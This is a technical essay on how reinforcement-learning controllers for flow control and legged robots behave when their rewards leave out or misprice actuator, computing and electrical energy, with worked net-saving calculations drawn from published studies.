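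An energy term also can't make up for poor sensing. With sensors spread through the wake, the net-power agent stopped the shedding and its jets settled to almost no flow. When Xia and colleagues moved the sensors to the rear face of the block, the agent removed only 56% of the avoidable drag, and its jets kept oscillating even though its reward penalized every movement. When they also gave the agent its last 27 readings and actions, it removed 97% and used much less jet power. Without that history, the agent wasted energy because it couldn't sense the flow well enough to calm it, not because it was exploiting a loophole.

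### What a penalty on action changes

*Drag Reduction in Flows Past 2D and 3D Circular Cylinders* (Chatzimanolakis, Weber and Koumoutsakos, 2023) reports the cylinder experiment with and without a penalty on action, at Reynolds numbers well above those of the calm-wake studies. Eight actuators around the cylinder can blow or suck at up to 15% of the cylinder's speed. One agent is rewarded only for low drag. The other agent's reward also includes a penalty, with a weight of 0.1, that grows with the overall strength of the eight actions.

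At a Reynolds number of 4000 and the highest permitted speed, the agent without a penalty cut the drag by 33% and the agent with one cut it by 32%. By the study's own measure, the penalised agent used about 25% less energy. With a limit of 10% of the cylinder's speed, it again used about 25% less by that measure, but it cut the drag by 19%, compared with 23% for the agent without a penalty.

That measure of energy is the average strength of the actions, not a power. If the penalty had weakened every jet by a quarter, kinetic power would have fallen by 58%, but the penalty's effect was uneven. The unpenalised agent ran an actuator on the front half of the cylinder steadily, although it did little to reduce drag. The penalised agent kept the same actuator around a small value. It also switched off the top and bottom actuators at times when doing so lost little. This is the clearest case in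 these studies of waste that a drag score doesn't measure. Turning down the front actuator would have changed the unpenalised agent's reward very little, so training did little to encourage this.

The actuators' speed limit probably mattered more than the penalty. It applied even to the agent trained without the penalty, and lowering it from 15% to 5% changed the drag much more than the penalty did. The drag figures are optimistic. When Chatzimanolakis and colleagues applied the unpenalised controller to a three-dimensional cylinder at Reynolds numbers from 1000 to 4000, it cut the drag by 14% to 18%, about half as much as in two dimensions.

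Sonoda and colleagues tried a similar repair in their turbulent channel. They subtracted d/2 times the average squared wall velocity from the reward and trained agents with several values of d. The agents trained in the small channel listed in the table.

| Weight d | Drag reduction, small channel | Drag reduction, full channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 38% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 7% |
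| 0.1 | 7% | 14% |

The paper also gives a figure of 31% for the unpenalised agent in the full channel. With a weight of 0.01, the agent learned to do almost nothing where the fluid above the wall was moving only slightly and to save its effort for strong motions. With the two larger weights, the abrupt switching disappeared and the controllers came to look like opposition control. Sonoda and colleagues suggest that opposition control is therefore optimal when effort is heavily penalised. These two agents resemble opposition control in the shape of their rule, but in the full channel they cut drag by only 7% and 14%, compared with 23% for opposition control.

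The larger weights were probably far too high. The paper's Reynolds numbers imply an uncontrolled friction coefficient of about 0.0083. With a weight of 0.01, blowing and suction at full strength would incur a penalty of 0.005, or 60% of the friction. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty would be six times the friction. Tonti and Vinuesa's friction agent, which ran close to the same speed limit in a similar channel, actually used energy equal to about 6% of the friction. By that rough comparison, even the smallest weight made the penalty about ten times too large, and under the largest an agent would do well to use almost no blowing or suction.

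## Which energy belongs in the sum?

The friction agent's 6% of pump power includes only the power that the wall delivers to the fluid. A plant with such a controller would pay for the electricity its actuators draw, which is more, because motors, valves and compressors turn part of their supply into heat. It would also pay to run the sensors and the computer that direct the actuators. The energy boundary separates the uses that count from those that don't.

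Counting more of the control system's energy use can turn a saving into a loss. In the earlier pump example, the gentle control saves 150 W and uses 30 W of actuation power. If those 30 W are the power that reaches the water, and only 40% of the actuators' electricity gets that far, the actuators draw 75 W and the net saving falls from 12% to 7.5%. If the sensors and computer draw another 90 W, the plant uses 15 W more than with no control.

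Energy use that is the same for every controller, such as that of shared sensors, doesn't affect the choice between controllers, but an engineer deciding whether to install any control at all has to count it. If a computer already runs for other reasons, its power can be left out of both decisions unless the new task increases it.

Even the power delivered to the fluid depends on whether one subtracts the work that the fluid does on the wall. Tonti and Vinuesa do not subtract it, which suits a device that can't recover that energy. If a device could recover some of it, the controllers in their comparison would use less power than their table shows.

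### Actuators that waste electricity

Let R be the raw saving and C the power delivered to the fluid, both as shares of the uncontrolled pump power. Let η be the fraction of the actuators' electricity that reaches the fluid. The net saving is then

R − C/η.

Tonti and Vinuesa do not make this calculation, but their published figures are enough to do it. The table divides their values of C by a range of assumed efficiencies. The last column shows their best agent, whose reward uses both friction and wall pressure.

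| Electricity that reaches the fluid | Friction agent | Opposition control | Friction and pressure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.1% | 22.9% | 34.0% |
| 80% | 24.6% | 22.9% | 33.9% |
| 65% | 22.9% | 22.8% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 33.6% |
| 30% | 12.3% | 22.6% | 33.0% |
| 10% | −27.1% | 21.6% | 30.1% |

The friction agent cuts drag by 8.89 points more than opposition control but uses 5.75 points more actuation power. The two therefore save the same net energy when 5.75/η equals 8.89, which gives the limit of about 65% from the last section. With less efficient actuators, opposition control saves more energy, although it has the smallest drag reduction in the comparison. Below about 18% efficiency, the friction agent uses more energy than it saves. The best agent saves more energy than opposition control until efficiency falls to about 2.5%.

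The channel exists only in a simulation, so nobody has measured η for it. The calculation also assumes the same efficiency for every controller, which probably makes the friction agent look better than it should. Its commands change faster than those of opposition control, and real devices tend to lose more energy when they switch faster.

The pump also wastes electricity, which helps the friction agent. If 80% of the pump's electricity reaches the water, each watt saved in the water cuts electricity use by 1.25 W. The comparison then depends on the actuators' efficiency relative to the pump's, so the actuator efficiency needed for a tie falls from 65% to about 52%.

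### What laboratories have measured

In an experiment, a force sensor measures drag directly. The power spent on control is harder to measure, and three groups that trained agents on physical models each handled this differently.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning for bluff body active flow control in experiments and simulations*, towed a cylinder 5 cm thick through a tank of water. Two thin cylinders spun in opposite directions just behind it. Fast spinning pulls the flow back around the rear of the main cylinder, which narrows the wake and lowers the drag. A sensor measured the total force on all three cylinders, and an agent read this measurement ten times a second and set the speeds of the two thin cylinders.

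The first reward depended on drag, with a small penalty on the sideways force. Within about ten runs, or half an hour, the agent learned to spin both thin cylinders at close to their maximum speed. The second reward was the power gained from lower drag minus the power lost to friction on the spinning surfaces. Fan and colleagues calculated the friction loss rather than measuring it, using a formula in which the loss grows with the cube of the spinning speed. Under this reward, the best constant speed is about 80% of the maximum, and the trained agent settled close to it. Its best runs scored slightly higher than any constant speed, which they attribute to the agent varying the speed during a run.

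An earlier version of the study, *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (2020), gives a drag coefficient of 1.17 with the thin cylinders still and 0.72 with both at full speed. The raw saving is 0.45, or 39%. At full speed, the friction formula gives 0.37 in the same units, or 83% of the saving. The net saving is about 7% and the gain is 1.2. At 80% of full speed, friction uses about half as much power.

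This sum still leaves out the losses in the motors, couplings and bearings. The towing speed was only 0.2 metres per second, so the power involved was tiny. At full speed, lower drag saved about 42 milliwatts and friction took about 35. If those losses exceeded the remaining 7 milliwatts, the control used more power than it saved. On a larger and faster body the same bearings would matter much less, so the experiment is weak evidence about the net saving of a full-size device.

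Amico, Cafiero and Iuso (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for active control of a three-dimensional bluff body wake*, used a one-tenth-scale model of a square-backed goods vehicle in a wind tunnel in Turin. Air blows from four slots along the edges of the model's back. The agent chooses the strength and pulsing frequency of the jets, and a load cell measures the drag. One reward counts only the drop in drag. The other is meant to include the power budget, but its extra term uses the average voltage at the air valves as a stand-in, with lower voltage giving a higher reward.

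Amico and colleagues say they used a stand-in because their usual measure of the jets' effort, based on the momentum of the air, was so small beside the drag reduction that it would hardly have affected the reward. They scaled the voltage term to about the same size as the drag term. To keep the agent from pursuing one alone, they doubled the reward when both terms were positive and nearly equal, and applied a penalty when the two differed by more than a set amount. They chose the weight on effort according to what they wanted the agent to learn, so it has no fixed relation to the power the jets use.

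With 29 pressure sensors, the agent trained on drag alone cut drag by 8.5%, and the agent with the voltage term cut it by 3.0%. The drag-only agent saved 7.0 units of drag per unit of jet momentum, and the other saved 9.7. A second pair of agents with 43 sensors gave similar results. The voltage term increased the drag saved per unit of jet momentum, as intended, but a higher ratio doesn't mean a larger net saving. If a unit of jet momentum counts the same as a unit of drag, the net saving is about 7.3% for the drag-only agent and 2.7% for the other. The order reverses only if jet momentum counts about six times as much.

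They could easily use that much energy, because the air comes from a compressed-air line that can run at up to 10 bar. Even an ideal compressor needs roughly 190 kilojoules to bring a kilogram of air to ten times atmospheric pressure, but a kilogram of air leaving a slot at 30 metres per second carries only about 0.45 kilojoules. If the sum included the compressor, both agents would probably lose energy, and the one that used less air would lose less. But a laboratory air line is not built to save energy, and no vehicle maker would copy it.

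Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, measured the electrical power their actuators used. Their model is an Ahmed body, a simple box shape that researchers use to study the flow behind cars, with two motorised flaps hinged to its rear side edges. The agent reads 64 pressure sensors on the back and moves the flaps 100 times a second. The reward has the same form as the net-power reward of Xia and colleagues' simulated block, but an instrument in the motor circuit measures the actuation power from voltage and current, instead of a formula estimating it. The baseline drag is the average during the pause before each run.

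After 300 training runs of 40 seconds each, the agent cut the drag by 3.64% at 15 metres per second. The table compares the agent with three simpler controllers that earlier researchers had designed from a mathematical model of the wake and tested on the same setup.

| Controller | Drag reduction | Flap power, as a share of the power saved | Net energy saved in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 3.64% | 15.8% | 372 J |
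| Loop-shaped | 2.00% | 24.0% | 185 J |
| Filtered | 1.60% | 15.0% | 165 J |
| Proportional | 0.90% | 11.0% | 108 J |

Counting the flaps' electricity does not change the order of the controllers here. The proportional controller has the highest gain, about 9 compared with about 6 for the learned one, but the smallest net saving. The learned controller's 372 joules in ten minutes average 0.62 W.

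### The power used to decide

Zhang and colleagues' reward leaves out the energy used by the computers. A workstation with a graphics processor runs the learned controller, and a separate real-time computer reads the sensors and drives the flaps. The learned controller beats the loop-shaped one by 187 joules in ten minutes, or 0.31 W. If running its neural network takes more than that much extra power compared with running the simpler rule, the ranking reverses. The paper does not report the workstation's power, but a computer with a graphics processor typically draws tens or hundreds of watts. A draw of 50 W would be about 80 times the net saving.

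The method could still save energy on a full-size car, because the saving grows with the vehicle's size and speed and the computer's power does not. Power lost to drag is proportional to frontal area and to the cube of speed. If the same percentages held for a car with a frontal area of 2.2 square metres at 30 metres per second, the net saving would be around 300 W, and a 50 W computer would use a sixth of it. Nobody has tested whether the percentages would hold on a real car.

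Training uses energy only once. Each training session took about four hours. If the computer drew 300 W throughout, the small model would have to run continuously for about 80 days to save as much energy as its training used, and the full-size car for about four hours.

This controller has to keep sensing and computing. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the recorded flap movements without sensor feedback, the drag reduction disappeared. For the Turin jets, by contrast, the agent only had to find six numbers, a strength and a frequency for each of three valves. After that, a simple timer could drive the valves and the agent's computer could be switched off.

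On some robots, the computer uses more power than the motors. In *Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Liu, Shi and Shin (2025) measured the power use of a small wheeled robot that drew a total of 30 to 90 W. The motors' share ranged from 16.6% to 54.6%. It was lowest when the robot steered itself, while the graphics processor alone took more than 37%. A reward that penalized only motor energy would have covered about a sixth of the power in that case.

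The computer also kept working at full rate while the robot stood still. Reducing how often it looked for objects, from six times a second to three, cut the power used for computing from 36.5 to 26.8 W. Liu and colleagues built a program that predicts the combined power of the motors and the computer and slows either down when it is safe. The program cut the robot's total power by 38.1%, while tasks took less than 6% longer.

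Most research on saving energy in robot software has looked at movement. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of 79 studies, describes motors and other actuators as the main consumers of energy and finds that 55 of the studies try to reduce actuator energy use. That emphasis is probably right for a heavy robot arm, but measurements by Liu and colleagues show that it isn't right for every robot.

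Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, in *Balancing Actuation and Computing Energy in Motion Planning*, work out when thinking longer stops being worthwhile. A robot that spends more time planning usually finds a shorter route, but planning also takes energy. The total is

E = (P_a / v) × L + P_c × t,

where P_a is the motor power, v the speed, L the length of the route, P_c the computer's power and t the planning time. As t increases, L gets shorter by less and less, while the second term keeps growing. A planner that minimises only the motors' energy goes on computing long after the total has started to rise.

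One of their examples is a toy car that uses 4.9 W at 5.4 metres per second, or about 0.9 joules per metre. With a computer that draws 7.5 W, one more second of planning uses as much energy as driving another 8 metres, so it saves energy only if it shortens the route by more than that. After each batch of work, their algorithm estimates whether more planning will save more energy than it uses, and stops when it won't. Making this estimate also uses some energy. They tested the algorithm on floor plans of ten university buildings. When a second of computing used as much energy as a metre of driving, the algorithm used less energy than planning for the maximum time in 90.6% of trials. When a second of computing used at least as much energy as three metres of driving, the figure was 99.7%. For a lorry, whose engine uses far more energy per metre, the computer's share would be negligible.

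### Putting computation into the reward

Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, put the cost of computing into the reward and let the agent decide how much to compute. They introduce the idea with a station that turns a solar panel to follow the sun. The agent could adjust the panel constantly and catch slightly more light, but each decision uses electricity that the station could otherwise have sold. The reward is therefore

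r = r_task − c,

where r_task is the energy gathered and c is the energy used for computing. The sun moves slowly, so an agent with this reward has a reason to check on it only now and then. The formula has no separate term for the motors that turn the panel. Unless r_task already allows for them, this reward also leaves out a cost.

The experiments use Atari video games; the solar panel is only an illustration. The baseline is a standard learning agent that makes 12 decisions per second. The modified agent chooses both an action and how long to hold it, so it can make between 1.5 and 12 decisions per second. An agent loses a fixed number of points for each decision. For each game, Orenstein and colleagues set this penalty to the average number of points the trained standard agent earns per decision, which gives the standard agent a net score of zero.

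Both agents trained for 40 million decisions. The modified agent made 3.6 decisions per second on average, and the standard agent made about 3.4 times as many. The modified agent scored higher in 75% of the 46 games. Its largest gain was 487% and its largest loss was 30%. In Pong, it decided more often just before it had to hit the ball and less often while the ball was moving away.

The higher scores are surprising for an agent that is penalized for computing. One possible reason is that the modified agent got more playing time from the same number of decisions, since each of its decisions covers more of the game. Orenstein and colleagues doubt this, because the agent's score did not improve most in the games where it saved the most decisions. They suggest that holding an action for longer may also help an agent learn which actions led to a reward.

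They also varied the penalty for each decision, from a tenth of the original to ten times as much. Agents made fewer decisions as the penalty rose. In Pong they still played well at very low decision rates, but in Breakout and Asterix, two of the other games, they sacrificed points to make fewer decisions. With no penalty, two agents with the same score would get the same reward, however many decisions they made.

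In these experiments, Orenstein and colleagues counted the controller's decisions instead of measuring its energy use in watt-hours, because the count doesn't depend on the hardware. That makes the results easier to reproduce, but a reward for a real solar station would need the energy per decision in the same units as the energy from the panel, measured on the station's own computer.

Public rankings of AI agents that write software or carry out tasks on the web often make a similar omission by listing success rates without running costs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks on which it compares 101 agents, lacks the detail needed to track the cost of each run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tracked costs across 21,730 runs, which totaled about $40,000, and found that making a model reason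 for longer lowered its accuracy in most cases. Using records from that leaderboard, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) lists, for seven benchmarks, the agents that no cheaper agent beats on accuracy. Each step up these lists leads to an agent with a higher cost and a higher score, but in 27 of 35 steps the data could not establish that the more expensive agent was really more accurate.

### Is the raw saving worth publishing on its own?

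The raw saving is worth publishing as a separate figure because actuators improve, and a net saving calculated for today's compressor may be out of date in ten years. Amico and colleagues also note that the efficiency of their jets depends on how the air is supplied. Their model used a pressurised supply, but a vehicle could take in air from the oncoming stream or use engine exhaust. For an intake, they give a formula that counts only the energy added to the air beyond what it already had. By that formula, a jet that leaves at the speed of the stream needs no energy, and its efficiency is infinite. (A full account would also include the drag that the intake causes.) The same 8.5% drag reduction could therefore give very different net savings.

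The raw saving can also answer a physics question. The upstream wave of Min and colleagues used more power than it saved, but it showed that blowing and suction can hold drag below the laminar level. Reporting only the net loss would have hidden that result.

Neither reason justifies leaving out the actuation power. The power delivered to the fluid depends on the flow and the control pattern, much as the drag does, so researchers can publish it without knowing which actuator anyone will use. Better motors reduce the electricity needed to deliver that power, but not the power itself. Given both the drag and the power delivered to the fluid, a reader can calculate the net saving for any actuator efficiency, as in the table above.

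Dividing the delivered power by the raw saving gives the efficiency below which the control uses more energy than it saves. This is 18% for Tonti and Vinuesa's friction agent, about 1% for their best agent, and 83% for the spinning cylinders of Fan and colleagues at full speed. Few small motors reach 83%. The raw savings are 32%, 34% and 39% respectively, so the control with the largest raw saving also needs the highest efficiency to save energy overall.

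Publishing both figures does not change a controller that is already trained. Even with perfectly efficient motors, the agent trained on drag would still spin Fan and colleagues' cylinders at nearly full speed, and friction with the water would use up about four fifths of the saving.

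## How do robots move when energy is not priced?

A legged robot can reach the same speed with many different movements, and some of them use several times as much energy as others. A reward that counts only speed does not favor the efficient ones. Most rewards for simulated robots include a penalty for effort, but its size varies greatly from robot to robot, and it does not measure energy.

### What the standard rewards contain

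Many researchers test learning algorithms on the simulated robots in Gymnasium, a software library that the Farama Foundation maintains. At every time step, the controller sends one command to each of the robot's motors and receives a reward of roughly the form

r = b + w v − c ‖a‖².

Here b is a survival bonus the robot earns as long as it has not fallen, v is its forward speed, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared commands. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, *Ant*, *Half Cheetah* and *Walker2D* pages give the default coefficients. The last two columns of the table, calculated from these coefficients, show the penalty when every motor runs at its limit and the forward speed that would earn the same number of points.

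| Robot | Survival bonus b | Speed weight w | Action weight c | Motors and limits | Penalty at full effort | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8, ±1 | 4 | 4 m/s |
| Half Cheetah | none | 1 | 0.1 | 6, ±1 | 0.6 | 0.6 m/s |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 17, ±0.4 | 0.27 | 0.22 m/s |
| Walker2D | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 6, ±1 | 0.006 | 0.006 m/s |

When Walker2D runs all its motors at full effort, it loses only as many points as it would by slowing down by 6 millimetres per second. Humanoid loses about 5% of its survival bonus at full effort. For Ant, the penalty at full effort is four times the survival bonus, so the penalty probably does restrain the robot.

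Ant and Humanoid also lose points for hard contact with the ground. In version 4 of Humanoid, a bug kept this penalty at zero, so anyone who trained on that version left it out without choosing to.

The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* explains how to load models of real robots into the same tasks, and recommends setting the action weight to 0 for prototyping, then increasing it as needed. Its examples use 0.001 for the four-legged ANYmal B, 0.05 for the smaller four-legged Go1, and 0 for the OP3 humanoid. Starting at 0 is sensible for getting a robot to move at all, but a designer who leaves the weight there once the robot walks has no effort term in the reward. The advice to increase it "as needed" also doesn't relate the weight to the power the motors draw.

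### Why squared action is not energy

An electric motor draws power for two purposes. It does mechanical work, at a rate equal to its torque τ times its speed ω, and it heats its own windings, at a rate equal to the square of the current I times the resistance R. The current is the torque divided by a property of the motor called the torque constant, k. The electrical power is therefore

P = τω + (R/k²) τ².

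Suppose a robot stands with bent knees, and one motor has to hold a torque of 1 N·m without moving. The motor has a torque constant of 0.1 N·m per ampere and a resistance of 0.2 ohms, so it needs 10 amperes, which produce 10² × 0.2 = 20 W of heat. The mechanical power is zero because nothing moves. The table compares this case with three others for the same motor.

| What the motor does | Torque | Speed | Squared torque | Mechanical power | Heat | Electrical power |
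|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds still | 1 N·m | 0 | 1 | 0 W | 20 W | 20 W |
| Drives the joint | 1 N·m | 20 rad/s | 1 | 20 W | 20 W | 40 W |
| Drives it faster with less torque | 0.5 N·m | 40 rad/s | 0.25 | 20 W | 5 W | 25 W |
| Brakes the joint | 1 N·m | −15 rad/s | 1 | −15 W | 20 W | 5 W |

A penalty on squared torque is the same in the first two rows, although the motor draws twice as much power in the second. A penalty on mechanical power is the same in the second and third rows, although one draws 40 W and the other 25 W. Squared torque is proportional to the heat, and mechanical power measures the rate of work, so calculating the total power requires both terms, with weights from the motor's data sheet.

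Squared action may not be squared torque. In many robots, the neural network sends each joint a target angle, and an inner controller converts the gap between the target and actual angles into torque. Designers often define the action as the target's offset from a normal standing pose. A robot standing in roughly that pose then has an action of zero, even though its motors produce torque to hold up its weight.

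Researchers who explicitly penalize energy tend to count only mechanical power, and they differ in how they treat braking. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) adds up torque times speed with its sign, so braking raises the score. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute value, so braking is penalized as much as driving. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) adds a training penalty on positive power alone, because a walking robot needs some braking to stay stable. For the braking motor in the table, these rules count −15 W, 15 W and 0 W respectively, while the motor draws 5 W.

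Huang and colleagues argue that friction and heat are hard to measure and that the motors' mechanical energy is the main part of the total. Mechanical energy may not be the main part for a robot that walks slowly on bent legs, because its motors spend much of their time close to the conditions in the first row of the table.

Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, avoid this gap by penalizing the sum of absolute torques. They reason that current is proportional to torque, and that mechanical power underestimates the current when a robot pushes hard but barely moves. Their penalty counts a motor that exerts torque while holding still. But it ignores joint speed, so it misses the mechanical work. It also understates how fast heat rises with torque, since doubling the torque doubles the penalty but quadruples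 the heat.

### Controllers that use only the extremes

When the reward doesn't penalize effort, the best input often jumps between the actuator's limits, as control theory predicts. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested whether trained agents do this on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots and simpler machines. Six of the eight rewards don't penalize action.

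A standard agent picks each motor command from a bell curve that covers the whole permitted range. Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin toss between the two limits, so every motor always ran at full strength in one direction or the other. They tried this with four learning algorithms, and on most tasks the restricted agents scored about as well as the standard ones.

The standard agents also came to use commands near the limits without being restricted to them, most clearly when they controlled a walker, a four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. The result was different in one of the two tasks with an action penalty, where a cart has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. The standard agent used extreme commands for the swing, then commands close to zero to keep the pole balanced. The restricted agent could also balance the pole, but it kept using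 full effort and incurring the penalty.

To check whether commands between the limits mattered, Seyde and colleagues trained new controllers to imitate the standard agents. Imitators restricted to the limits performed about as well as unrestricted ones on every task except the humanoid. The researchers also tested both kinds of agent with sensor noise, delays and altered body weights, and found them similarly robust. They suggest that the robot's body smooths out the jumps between commands. In simulation, these jumps lose almost no points. Real motors would heat up and wear out faster, but the study did not measure energy.

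Controllers trained without a torque penalty seem to use far more torque than their tasks require. Peri and colleagues trained controllers on ten simulated walking, running, standing and sitting tasks, using a method that removes the part of each energy-saving update that would affect the task reward. These controllers used 64% less torque on average than those trained without a torque penalty, with comparable task performance.

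Seyde and colleagues also trained the walker and the four-legged robot with a penalty on large commands, a penalty on changes between consecutive commands, or both. Commands became smaller and smoother. The four-legged robot sometimes scored lower on the original reward, which they describe as a possible result of careless reward design. A robot that had started to save effort would also be expected to score lower, because the original reward doesn't count the saving. Without a measure of power, it is unclear which description fits better.

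### Gaits that appear when energy has a price

Horses walk, trot and gallop at different speeds, and biologists have explained the switches by the energy each gait uses. Engineers usually program such gaits into robots by hand. Fu and colleagues instead trained a controller for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg, without specifying how the legs should move. The reward is

r = −20 |v − v*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 P + 20 v*,

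where v* is the target speed, P is the mechanical power of the 12 motors and the last term is a survival bonus.

Three controllers trained with the same reward weights but different target speeds learned different gaits. At 0.375 metres per second, the robot walked, moving one leg at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonal legs in step. At 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The physical robot moved its feet in the same order as the simulated one. The table compares the mechanical energy the simulated robot used per metre with that of model predictive control, which plans each movement from a model of the robot. The model predictive controller used hand-coded versions of the three gaits and did not directly minimize energy.

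| Target speed | Gait | Learned controller | Hand-coded gait | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 65% |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 47% |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 3% |

The energy saving almost disappears at the highest speed. The comparison also makes two changes at once, replacing a planned controller with a learned one and adding a penalty for energy use.

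In a separate test, Fu and colleagues removed only the energy term. Every controller then tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency, and one simulated robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. They warn that such movements can burn out real motors and do not transfer to hardware. They show these controllers' foot contacts but not their energy use, so the amount of energy wasted is unknown.

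An energy penalty was not enough by itself to produce stable, efficient gaits. Fu and colleagues trained the robots on slightly uneven ground. When they used perfectly flat ground instead, all ten training runs produced tilted, unstable gaits, even with the energy penalty. A single controller trained on all speeds at once learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds, where that gait is inefficient, so they had to train it first to copy the three specialist controllers.

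They also compare the robot with animals using the Froude number, which is squared speed divided by the product of gravity and hip height. The robot's values for walking, trotting and bouncing were 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11, very close to those at which sheep change gait. But the researchers chose the target speeds, which largely determine these numbers. The more informative result is that each speed produced the gait a sheep would use.

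### Cost of transport

Energy per metre can't be used to compare a 5 kg robot with a 50 kg one. Engineers therefore divide power by weight times speed, which gives the cost of transport:

cost of transport = P / (m g v).

Here m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The result is the energy used per metre divided by the robot's weight, so it has no units. If Fu and colleagues' figures are in joules, their robot's mechanical cost of transport was about 0.26 when walking, 0.35 when trotting and 0.77 when bouncing.

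The mechanical version counts only the motors' work in P. The total version counts everything the robot draws, including the power lost as heat in the motors and the power used by the sensors and computer. Steven Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues published both for several walkers in *Science* in 2005. Their mechanical figures count only positive work, so the table adds the positive-work figure for the baseline controller that Choi and colleagues trained for a simulated Unitree G1, a modern humanoid, at 1 metre per second.

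| Walker | Mechanical cost of transport | Total cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Cornell biped | 0.055 | 0.2 |
| Honda Asimo (estimate) | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Unitree G1 (simulated) | 0.33 | not given |

The Cornell biped was a research robot based on passive walkers, machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors. Asimo, a conventional humanoid that controlled its joints tightly at every moment, used about 16 times as much total energy for its weight and distance. Even the Cornell biped used nearly four times as much energy in total as it did in mechanical work, so a reward that counts only mechanical work would cover about a quarter of its consumption.

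The gap between the versions of cost of transport widens at low speed, because the electronics draw power even when the robot moves slowly. The G1 weighs 33 kg, so each 100 W of heat and electronics would add 0.31 to its cost of transport at 1 metre per second and 0.61 at half that speed.

Choi and colleagues applied the idea of the passive walker to training. Early on, they tilted gravity by 5 degrees in the simulator, as if the G1 were walking downhill, and added a reward for keeping to a range of speeds and a penalty on positive work. They then removed all three and finished training on the baseline reward, which already contained an effort term. The baseline controller's cost of transport, including braking work, was 0.45 at 1 metre per second. The new training lowered the cost of transport by 9.7% at that speed and by 15.2% at 2 metres per second. Without the tilt, the reduction at 1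 metre per second was 5.9%. Both the baseline and the new controllers ended training on the same reward, so the effort term alone didn't determine how efficient the final gait would be.

On the physical G1, the cost of transport for forward walking fell by 16.3% when the reward also favored movements that resemble human walking, and by 4.5% when it didn't. The 4.5% reduction was within the variation between trials. Choi and colleagues tested one trained controller for each version, over 258 metres of walking in total.

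Huang and colleagues set a limit on energy, instead of a penalty, for BRUCE, a humanoid that is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. They report that the physical robot used about a sixth of the energy it used under model predictive control, and less than half of what it used under standard reinforcement learning. Their limit for walking at 0.1 metres per second is 2.5 W of mechanical power, which is a cost of transport of about 0.53. At that speed, electronics that drew only 5 W would add another 1.06 to the cost of transport.

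Changing a robot's body, as well as its controller, can reduce its energy use. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) reports that a physical four-legged robot with a learned controller used significantly less energy per metre when its feet were fitted with springs of suitable stiffness.

Peri and colleagues measured electric current on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They trained one controller with no torque penalty and another with a small one. The robot drew 31% less current with the penalized controller when standing still. A standing robot does almost no mechanical work, so a penalty on mechanical power would have missed most of this difference. When told to walk 12 feet, the robot with the unpenalized controller made large, unsafe jumps and failed to finish. The two controllers had performed about equally well in simulation, so their simulated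 scores did not reveal the problem. When walking, the robot drew slightly more current with the penalized controller than with the manufacturer's (7.04 against 6.46), but the difference was within the spread between trials.

### When the penalty is too heavy

Too large a penalty can be worse than none, because the cheapest thing for a robot to do is usually nothing. In Fu and colleagues' training, the robot first learned to stand still with minimal energy use, and only later began to move. Their reward shows why it did not stay there. Up to the target speed, the survival bonus cancels the penalty for being too slow. Leaving aside the small terms for drifting and turning, the reward becomes

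r = v (20 − w E),

where w is the weight on energy and E is the mechanical energy per metre. Standing still earns zero. Moving earns more as long as w × E is less than 20. With their weight of 0.04, and again taking the energy figures as joules, the product is 1.2 for the walk and 3.6 for the bounce.

A heavier weight on energy can stop a robot from running while leaving a slow walk worthwhile. At a weight of about 0.1, a robot told to run at 1.5 metres per second would earn as much reward by trotting at about 1 metre per second as by bouncing at the speed it was given. Above about 0.22, bouncing would earn less than standing still. Walking would remain worthwhile until the weight reached 0.65.

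In experiments by Peri and colleagues, a simulated dog whose task was to run crawled instead when the torque penalty had a weight of 0.1. Weights of 0.001 and 0.01 gave about the same task score as no penalty, but the amount of torque differed. A weight of 0.1 worked well for walking, and for a humanoid whose task was to sit, 0.1 and 0.01 worked equally well.

The robot's size also matters, particularly for a penalty on squared torque. A robot twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much and has levers twice as long, so it needs about 16 times the torque to hold the same pose. The squared torque is then 256 times larger, while the reward for a given speed stays the same. This may partly explain why the Farama Foundation's example weight is 50 times smaller for the ANYmal B than for the Go1.

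A survival bonus makes it more attractive to stand still, because moving risks a fall that ends the episode. Gymnasium's Humanoid earns 5,000 points by standing for a full episode of 1,000 steps. Walking at 1 metre per second earns at most 6.25 points per step, so a robot that falls before step 800 scores less than one that stands throughout. With a penalty on action, the robot has to walk for longer to match the standing score.

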